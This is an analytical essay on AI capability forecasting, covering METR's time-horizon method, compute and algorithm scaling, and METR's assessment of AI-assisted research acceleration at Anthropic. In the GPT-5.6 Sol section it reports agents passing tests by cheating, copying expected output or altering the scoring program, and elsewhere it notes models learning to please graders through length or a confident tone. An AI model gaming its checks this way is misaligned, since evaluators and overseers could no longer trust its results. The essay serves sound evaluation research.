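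Now suppose that training runs stop getting bigger. Algorithms still provide 1.6 doublings of effective compute a year, which at the same ratio gives 1.35 doublings of the horizon, or one about every nine months. The result depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Doublings of effective compute per year, with compute growing 5x | Horizon doubling time if compute stops growing |
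|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.9 | 8.9 months |
| 6x | 4.9 | 6.8 months |
| 16x | 6.3 | 5.7 months |
| 60x | 8.2 | 5.0 months |

If algorithms account for more of the past gains, a halt in compute growth would matter less. The calculation assumes that effective training compute explains all the growth in horizons, which leaves out extra inference compute and better scaffolds. It also assumes that the ratio will stay the same and, above all, that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without growth in compute.

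That last assumption is doubtful. Researchers discover better algorithms by training many trial models and keeping what works, and Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Whitfill and colleagues build this dependence into their model. They write the horizon as Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. A improves according to

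dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute available for experiments, and β and λ are positive numbers. Because β is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Compute then drives everything, both directly through C and indirectly through A, and halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the horizon. If compute stopped growing altogether, algorithms would go on improving for a while, but by a smaller percentage each year.

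An appendix to the paper also accounts for the contribution of human researchers. Under its estimates, the horizon would double about every five years if the research staff grew 1.6x a year and compute stayed constant, compared with nine months in the simple calculation. Past data can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because compute for training and compute for experiments have both been growing rapidly.

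Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. The model then projects a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the trend suggests. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If larger models also bring diminishing returns, a one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years behind the trend instead of two.

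These dates already look too late, or at least too dependent on an old plan. The forecast starts from the older trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months, and money for compute has since become easier to find. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8x in 2026. The model's basic claim, that algorithmic progress depends on compute, doesn't rely on the dates.

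### Chips, power, data and money

In 2024 Epoch AI researchers judged that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, would probably be feasible by 2030. They thought electric power and chip production were the tightest constraints. Two of their colleagues later argued that growth will slow because bigger computing sites take longer to plan and build, which forces companies to commit money before they know whether the last model paid off.

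Money may limit the growth of compute before power does. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Joel Becker, a co-author of the slowdown paper, described forecasts in which physical limits remain manageable through 2030, but said that neither large technology companies nor governments can raise spending indefinitely. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, each year's run uses 5x as much compute as the last, and compute per dollar rises 40% a year. The cost then rises about 3.6x a year and passes $1 trillion in the sixth year. Companies can pay for a few more years of such growth only if revenue rises almost as fast.

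A need for new experimental data could also limit progress. Models have learned mostly from what people had already written down, whereas a scientist also has to run experiments and wait for the results. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that progress would slow if models came to need such new observations, but finds no sign of this so far. This is unsurprising for software, because a computer can generate new coding problems and check the answers within seconds. An agent learning to run a drilling programme would have to wait much longer for feedback.

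Cost also limits which tasks are worth giving to an agent. If each attempt costs *a* dollars, checking it costs *c* dollars and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, then a successful result costs (*a* + *c*)/*p* on average. Suppose a job would take a programmer 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200. If the agent's attempt costs $300, a review costs $150 and half the attempts succeed, each success costs $900, and the agent is worth using. On a harder job with the same costs but a 20% success rate, each success costs $2,250, so the programmer is cheaper even though the agent can do the job.

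If inference became ten times cheaper, the harder job would cost $900, and the agent would be worth using again. But $750 of that pays people to review five attempts, and cheaper chips won't reduce it. This limit is especially likely to affect long judgment tasks because experts take a long time to check the work.

### Was reinforcement learning a one-time boost?

Early in 2026 the essay *METR Time Horizons* argued that the recent fast growth in time horizons would soon end. Horizons had grown about 10x a year since 2024, compared with about 3x before, and the essay attributed much of the difference to reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning takes up only 1% of a developer's training compute, multiplying it by ten adds just 9% to the total. When it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Developers can therefore expand it very quickly at first, but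 later only about as fast as their total training compute grows. The essay predicted that the old seven-month doubling time would return in 2026 or 2027, but that the gains from the fast years would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times longer than under the older trend.

The argument about budgets is sound, but the predicted slowdown hasn't clearly appeared. In METR's tests, horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. Some commenters on the essay saw an earlier slowdown in the 80% horizons, whose growth had returned to roughly its old rate after OpenAI's o3 model of 2025. This is weak evidence because 80% horizons depend heavily on how METR fits its curves. The prediction could still come true in 2027. Reinforcement learning may also have slowed as expected while something else compensated, perhaps AI systems now helping to improve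 the algorithms.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next model. If this speeds up algorithmic progress, each model helps produce a better one sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement. METR looked for this effect in Anthropic's private records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

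Earlier, in May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its argument about automated research. METR objected, for example, that the staff survey was too small and that the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before it replaced researchers entirely.

For the new assessment, METR staff worked with internal data from 12 August to 29 October, Infobae reports. According to METR's list, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, the material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, data on training compute and staffing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews.

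The main published measurement of the recent speed-up in AI progress uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and the newest internal models account for the difference. METR, which also considers unpublished evidence, judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

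METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing and contributed to progress, but it wasn't growing faster than before. METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it calls this figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal when the acceleration began in late 2025.

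Anthropic's staff told METR that the help comes mainly from AI assisting people, although fully autonomous contributions may soon play a larger part. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports on an internal test of one well-defined part of the work, making a piece of code run faster. A Claude model of May 2025 made the code run about 3 times as fast, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. But Anthropic says the models still lag well behind people in "research taste", the judgment of which problems are worth solving.

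It is much harder to tell how much more productive the researchers are. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the gain from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output if the code is as good and as concise as before. Other METR staff disagree with him. He is assuming a lot about the code, because models can easily write long programs.

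### What caused the speed-up?

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted METR's report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes the breakdown of progress between compute, data and algorithms, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. Outsiders would need that breakdown to judge the 80% figure. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but he accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check.

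The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano replied that rising inputs explain much of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes a similar reaction among sceptics in the industry, who observed that spending on compute is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. METR's finding about training compute only partly addresses these objections, because the compute used to run research and development (R&D) experiments could have grown faster even if training compute did not.

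Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, develops this objection with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Labour here includes work by both people and AI. The formula can be combined with the illustrative figures used earlier, in which training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms originally improved 3x a year:

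| Increase in effective research labour | Overall speed-up if R&D compute stays on its old path | Overall speed-up if R&D compute rises by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 4x | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| 8x | 1.9x | 3.8x |
| 12x | 2.2x | 5.5x |

A speed-up of 1.9x would need about eight times as much research labour if R&D compute stayed on its old path, but only a little over three times as much if R&D compute rose in step. The figures are industry-wide estimates rather than Anthropic's own, so the table only shows how much the labour needed depends on R&D compute. It also suggests that a doubling of researchers' output, the lower bound Kwa calculates, would be too small to explain METR's result by itself.

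Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. When he counts that compute, the share of the acceleration due to AI drops below 50%. This is plausible under the formula, because if labour and R&D compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

But if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the purchase is partly an effect of AI too. A government considering a cap on R&D compute should still count the purchase separately, since a cap could slow progress even if the models kept improving. But someone asking whether the feedback will continue should count the purchase as part of the feedback, which can continue only while the company can afford more chips.

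Other critics doubt that the trend doubled, or that AI assistance caused the change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports an objection from Toby Ord, who points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4x, which is just below METR's statistical interval for the index but within its broader range of 1.3 to 3. The researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the index was only the part Anthropic let it publish. If he is right, outsiders have to take METR's judgement on trust.

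The most interesting alternative explanation is reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same one-time switch a year later. If AI assistance were the cause, one might also expect a second speedup at OpenAI, which has its own coding agents. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look more impressive.

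This explanation accounts for the timing of the change but doesn't refute METR's account of the present, because reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could now be sustaining it. After a one-time switch, Anthropic's index should keep rising at its new, steady rate and eventually slow down, whereas a growing contribution from AI should make it rise faster and faster. A year of noisy scores is too little to distinguish these patterns, but another year or two might be enough.

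Progress can also speed up without the speedup sustaining itself. Shortly before METR's report came out, Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each improvement leads to a further improvement a tenth to a fifth as large. The total gain is then at most 25% larger than the original one, because 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. METR's 80% figure suggests stronger feedback than that, but even strong feedback fades if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

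METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Its evidence comes mostly from tasks that are easy to score, and a doubling in the pace of progress on those tasks doesn't imply the same for open-ended work.

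## Controlled tests on tasks with checkable answers

Tasks that are easy to score allow the best-controlled experiments, because researchers can give people and agents the same task and compare the results. METR's time-horizon tests are the best known of these experiments, and most claims about how long agents can work unaided are based on them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Every task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 228 of these tasks. METR wants a long task to be a single piece of work, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts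 as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. By that rule, the long lists of records in Willette and colleagues' experiment weren't long tasks.

Next, METR finds out how long people take to do the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. A third person who gives up after eight hours doesn't change the result. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times its own testers took when they checked the task.

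METR staff then use a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold for the model. They launch six independent runs on each task in the main set, about a thousand runs in total, with a limit on tokens and time. A program scores each run. Software and human reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating, and the human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes people, the agent's probability of success is

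p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

which is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. H is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals H, whatever the value of β. The parameter β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. Then (t/H)^β must equal ¼, so t = H × 4^(−1/β), and the slope alone fixes the ratio between the two horizons.

| Slope β | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the 50% horizon is 40 hours |
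|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 20 hours |
| 1 | 0.25 | 10 hours |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 4 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 2.5 hours |

Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% horizon of 27 minutes imply a slope of about 0.58. In its note on the method's limitations, METR says a more flexible curve would be better, since this one can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately. METR kept the simple curve partly because the 80% figure began as an afterthought and partly because it wanted people to understand the method.

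### From minutes to a working week

The early figures are out of date, but they show how much the measurement has changed. The first four come from Lee and the fifth from METR's own chart.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
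| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's current results. On a new set of tasks, TH2, the 50% horizons of leading public models are near a working week and double about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America reports that TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set. TH2 also includes some judgment tasks, on which the models do worse.

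METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. In 2025 it also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a definite date, but the exponential trend fitted much better than either.

The estimated doubling time is sensitive to the choice of tasks. In January METR (2026) released an enlarged task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new horizons fell within the old intervals, yet the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from about 10x a year to about 17x. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost the same as the estimate before the January revision. Because the tasks and the models changed at the same time, the move from 89 days to 110 doesn't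 show that growth slowed.

Horizon estimates for individual models also change. METR originally gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but Lee lists about 3 hours for the same model.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned readers to take the noise in this measurement seriously.

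The formula shows why. Imagine that all of the long tasks in a test take people 12 hours, that there are 20 of them, and that the slope is 0.6. An agent that solves 10 has a horizon of 12 hours. The horizon rises very quickly with each further success:

| Long tasks solved, out of 20 | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12 hours |
| 12 | 24 hours |
| 14 | 49 hours |
| 16 | 121 hours |

Two more successes double the horizon, and six more multiply it by ten. METR's actual calculation is more complex because it also fits the slope, using all its tasks, but it has the same weakness. METR extrapolates any horizon beyond the longest tasks in the test from the shape of the curve. It therefore added a warning to its chart in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

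Data can be scarce even within the range of task lengths that the test covers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* says the test covers only 14 samples. That can't be true of the whole set, which has over a hundred tasks, but it may be about right for tasks of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 had their horizons. The article also reports METR's view that the top of Opus 4.5's interval, more than 20 hours, was probably noise from limited data. With so little data near the horizon, the results depend more on how they are analyzed, and METR found in March that this sensitivity was growing as models solved more of the tasks.

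Human times are a second and growing source of error. Timing a week-long task requires several professionals to spend a week each on it, and some will fail, so METR relies more on estimates for long tasks. The blogger ErnestScribbler reran the analysis allowing for error in the human times (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). This widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. If METR's times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

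Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This is at least partly because if every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it can change the doubling time. For example, if the people METR hires for hard tasks are better than those it hires for easy tasks, hard tasks will look shorter than they would for a typical professional. If a typical professional's time grows as METR's recorded time to the power 1.2, horizons in that professional's hours have been doubling every 3.0 months instead of every 3.6. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

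The trend is better supported than any single model's estimate. The claim that time horizons have been doubling every few months draws on estimates for many models, whose errors partly cancel, whereas a claim that one model can do a week's work depends on that model's results on a few long tasks.

### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR measured the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

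An agent cheats on a test like this when it gets a passing score without doing the work, for instance by finding and copying the expected output or by changing the scoring program. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, leave it out, or accept the pass. The measured time horizon is shortest if these runs count as failures and longest if they count as passes.

The curve can produce a gap this large from a fairly modest disagreement over which runs succeeded. Assume a slope of 0.6, which is not METR's figure. An agent that succeeds on 50% of 11.3-hour tasks has, by definition, a horizon of 11.3 hours. If its success rate on those tasks were 75%, the horizon would be 71 hours, and at 87% it would pass 270 hours. So if the reviewers reclassified about a third of the runs on long tasks as successes, the horizon would grow from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven working weeks.

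Every way of counting runs in which the model cheated has a flaw. Scoring them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do those tasks honestly. Leaving them out probably overstates its ability if it cheats more when it is stuck, because the remaining tasks are then the ones it finds easier. Counting them as successes measures how well the model satisfies the scoring program rather than whether it can do the task. Closing the loophole and running the task again is better, but that takes time, and the model may find another loophole.

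The strict figure is still the most useful of the three. It counts only work the reviewers believed was done, so 11.3 hours is a fair estimate of what the model showed it could do. The other two figures rely partly on guesses about what it might have done.

### Tasks that developers train on

Critics of METR's chart mostly accept that the numbers went up. They doubt that the numbers mean what people take them to mean.

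Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He draws on METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended choices and value judgments. No task involves working with or against another agent. Few require the agent to economise on a scarce resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. Deleting the wrong file on a company's live system might end the project, but an agent that does so in a sealed test can often restore it.

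METR agrees with much of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and says that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In a follow-up, agents scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

A deeper problem than realism is that easily tested tasks are also easy to train on, because METR's test and reinforcement learning both need a quick automatic score. The test therefore samples the kind of work on which developers can most easily improve their models, and *METR Time Horizons* adds that developers concentrate on coding anyway. METR keeps some tasks private, which stops a model from memorising the answers but doesn't stop a developer from training on thousands of similar tasks. Such training is legitimate, and a model that has practised debugging really is better at debugging. But its test result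 is weaker evidence of how well it does work that nobody can practise in this way.

METR replies that it compared horizons across other domains and found similar exponential trends, although at very different levels. It expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In a comment on Transformer, Witkin answers that the other benchmarks have the same faults, and some are worse. He says that annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are just as artificial, and the leading developers train hard for all of these benchmarks. If he is right, ten benchmarks that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

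Benchmarks are no longer the only evidence that agents are improving, though criticism of them has some merit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours at the company rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. However, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is 33 times as long on benchmarks as on OpenAI's own tasks. METR's chart seems to show the right direction but greatly overstate how much ordinary work an agent can take over.

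### Success half the time

Marcus objects that the chart's headline figure requires only 50% success, when generative AI's main weakness is unreliability. When Claude Mythos Preview reached the edge of METR's measurements, some forecasters worried that the chart no longer worked. Marcus replied that it still had plenty of room at an 80% success threshold, and more at 95%. He was right, since reports put Mythos's 80% horizon at three to four hours, well within the range METR could measure.

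METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. If that is right, requiring more reliability delays when an agent can do a given task but doesn't put the task out of reach. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, so it lags by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the current pace. The 99% horizon is about 2,100 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it lags by 11 doublings, or more than three years.

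These delays are only as reliable as the curve used to estimate them. For Opus 4.5, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which isn't credible. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because small defects in the test would affect the results. If one task in fifty is broken, even a perfect agent scores 98%. The 80% horizon also hasn't always risen with the 50% horizon. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, though some of this may come from the way METR's curve links the two.

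Agents tend to succeed at a given task nearly every time or hardly ever, so a 50% success rate does not mean an even chance on every task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is more useful to an employer than an even chance on every task, provided that somebody can find out which tasks are which. An agent that always converts one kind of database correctly is dependable at that job, whatever its average success rate. Success on a new task is still uncertain, and new tasks matter most for an agent working without supervision.

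*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues the opposite, that fixed success rates understate progress, because people also become less reliable on longer tasks. In METR's data, people finished only a little over 20% of the 12-hour tasks they attempted, but an agent must finish 50% to be credited with a 12-hour horizon. The essay proposes instead using the task length at which the agent and people succeed equally often.

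The idea is reasonable, but the resulting number is extremely unstable. Two logistic curves with horizons H₁ and H₂ and slopes β₁ and β₂ cross where

ln t = (β₁ ln H₁ − β₂ ln H₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

As the agent's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point can grow without limit. Ordinary data can therefore produce a figure like the one in the title, more than 800,000 years. The essay's author accepts that horizons are sensitive to the human results and that METR needs better ones. Using a stronger set of human results moved the estimated date at which agents match people from early 2026 to late 2026. The people in METR's tests were also unfamiliar with the work, and some may have given up on tasks they would have finished in a real job. Being more reliable than they were is a low standard for a company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised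 for a week.

### Human time and difficulty

The method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead used data from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises at close to the steady rate METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

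The famous trend is probably partly an illusion in its early years, but the finding makes the recent growth look more impressive. By Lee's figures, horizons rose tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, doubling every 6.3 months, mostly across the flat stretch where progress should have been easy. They then rose 18-fold in the 14 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months, even though each doubling is harder in that range. Two pairs of models are a crude basis for a comparison, but the flat stretch can't explain why growth sped up after models had passed it.

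The flat stretch is a bigger problem for 80% horizons, many of which fell inside it until recently. When 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, a slight change in an agent's results can move its 80% point from one end of that range to the other. This may partly explain why estimates of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon disagreed so much.

An agent's performance depends on the kind of work as well as its length. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on 396 tasks in several domains and sorted the tasks by how long they should take. A score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The models that did best on short tasks often did not do best on long ones.

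If those results hold up, "time horizon" is a useful idea for software and close to meaningless for document processing. When success hardly depends on task length, β is close to zero, and the 50% point has to be extrapolated, perhaps to months or years. That figure would be no reason to trust the agent with a year of paperwork, because it gets something wrong about a quarter of the time even on short jobs. Partial credit isn't a probability of success, so the scores can't go straight into METR's formula, but the contrast between the two domains is too large for the scoring alone to explain.

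How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. METR's professionals start each task with little knowledge of the project, and METR says its horizons are best thought of as the work of a new employee or a freelancer in that position. Somebody who already knows the code can be much faster. Naam cites an estimate that the gap can be as large as tenfold, in which case an agent with a 40-hour horizon could replace a week of a newcomer's work but only half a day of work by the person who maintains the program. Witkin also objects that METR's sample of people is small and biased towards its own peers. METR says that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they may well be faster than the average programmer. That would shorten the measured horizons, whereas unfamiliarity with the code lengthens them.

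Nguyen and Fithian would keep the measure, but they recommend that anyone who publishes a time horizon also publish plots showing how well human time predicts difficulty across the tasks, especially now that the tasks are getting longer. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on diagnostics in the November update.

### Lower bounds and ceilings

If an agent completes a 12-hour task in a sealed environment without help, and reviewers find no sign of cheating, that is solid evidence that the model can do that task. A horizon generalises from many such successes, so it gives a lower bound on what agents can do unaided on tasks like METR's, with the scaffold and token limit METR used. A better scaffold or a larger token budget might raise it. The lower bound should be the bottom of the interval, which for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours rather than 12. It should also fall within the range of task lengths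 tested. A 270-hour horizon isn't a valid lower bound if the test had no tasks that long.

Failures are much harder to interpret. Even when the test setup didn't cause them, a few failures are consistent with a wide range of true success rates. An agent that succeeds on 25% of week-long tasks would still fail all ten in a test about 6% of the time. Its failures are also weak evidence about what a model released six months later could do.

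A ceiling would eventually bend the trend in horizons, but the bend would be hard to detect early on. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. It decided against this because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Suppose that growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling the horizon has already reached, as is usual for such a curve. If the ceiling is twice today's horizon, then today's horizon is half of what a pure exponential would have given. Even a shortfall that large would not show up in a single model's result, since the top of Opus 4.6's interval is 13 times the bottom. If the ceiling is ten times today's horizon, the doubling time has so far lengthened from, for example, 3.6 months to 4.0. That 12-day difference is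 smaller than the 20 days by which METR's estimate moved in January when it changed the tasks.

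## Controlled tests of judgment and open-ended work

No quick test can show whether a research question was worth asking. This makes it harder for developers to train agents for judgment tasks and for evaluators to measure how well agents do them.

### What happens without a quick score

A reinforcement-learning run can involve millions of attempts, each of which needs a score. A computer can test a million programs cheaply. If experts instead spent an hour on each of a million research proposals, at $100 an hour, the scoring would cost $100 million and take about 500 person-years of work. Spending more money doesn't help when the score depends on a slow outcome. If a research direction needs two years to prove its worth, the score for that attempt arrives two years later.

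Developers therefore use substitutes, such as a second AI model that grades each attempt against a list of criteria. How well this works depends on how closely the grades follow quality. Suppose a developer has a model attempt a task ten times and trains it towards the attempt with the highest grade. If quality follows a bell curve and the grades are perfect, the chosen attempt will on average be 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the grades correlate with quality at only 0.3, the advantage shrinks to 0.46 standard deviations. The model also learns whatever else raises the grade, such as length or a confident tone.

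Evaluators need many expert ratings to measure an agent's judgment precisely. If experts approve 6 of an agent's 10 proposals, the 95% interval for its true approval rate runs from 26% to 88%. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a model with a 50% approval rate from one with 70% would require rating about 93 proposals from each. At an hour per rating, that is nearly 190 hours of expert time for one comparison. This is one reason most benchmarks, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In a workplace, people may disagree about whether a job succeeded.

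Deadlines make this worse by limiting how much experts can read. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release in September, and tested it on five tasks.

### METR's judgment tasks

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research, alongside the checkable tasks on which leading models had horizons near a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes one judgment task in which models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments.

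Designing an evaluation is a good test of research judgment because the designer has to find something worth measuring that existing tests miss and anticipate how a model might cheat. A program can check whether the evaluation runs, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether the results would be worth having. Even an expert can only predict this, because an evaluation proves useful only when researchers learn something from it.

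According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The same article says that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which could be consistent with the rating if an evaluation can clear the bar without being ready for use. The summary of Faisal's article contradicts the rating by saying that no model cleared the bar. METR's own wording is the better guide, and it describes a large improvement that results in a marginal pass.

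The improvement doesn't establish a growth rate. Task length can be measured in doublings, but nobody knows how far "clearly below" is from "borderline above", or how far either is from an evaluation that METR would be glad to adopt. Two ratings a year apart would be equally consistent with steady progress and with a single jump followed by a plateau. Faisal adds that the pace of future progress is hard to forecast because METR's set has so few judgment tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

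Models fell short of human performance on the philosophical arguments. METR's September evaluation of Opus 5.5 included LMCA, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, and the November task may well be the same or closely related. Scoring arguments is relevant to AI research because an agent that works alone has to do something similar whenever it decides which of its own ideas to drop before spending a week on them.

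When people's ratings serve as the answer key, even a judge who knew the true quality of every argument would not get a perfect score. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5 because each contains random error, that judge's ratings would correlate at only √0.5, or about 0.71, with either expert's. A middling score can therefore be close to the best possible one, so a comparison with people is essential. Random error can't explain why people beat the models, because it lowers people's scores too. Shared taste might explain part of the gap. If the people taking the test and the people who wrote the answer key learned philosophy in the same circles, they may agree for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the arguments.

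### Two complete research projects

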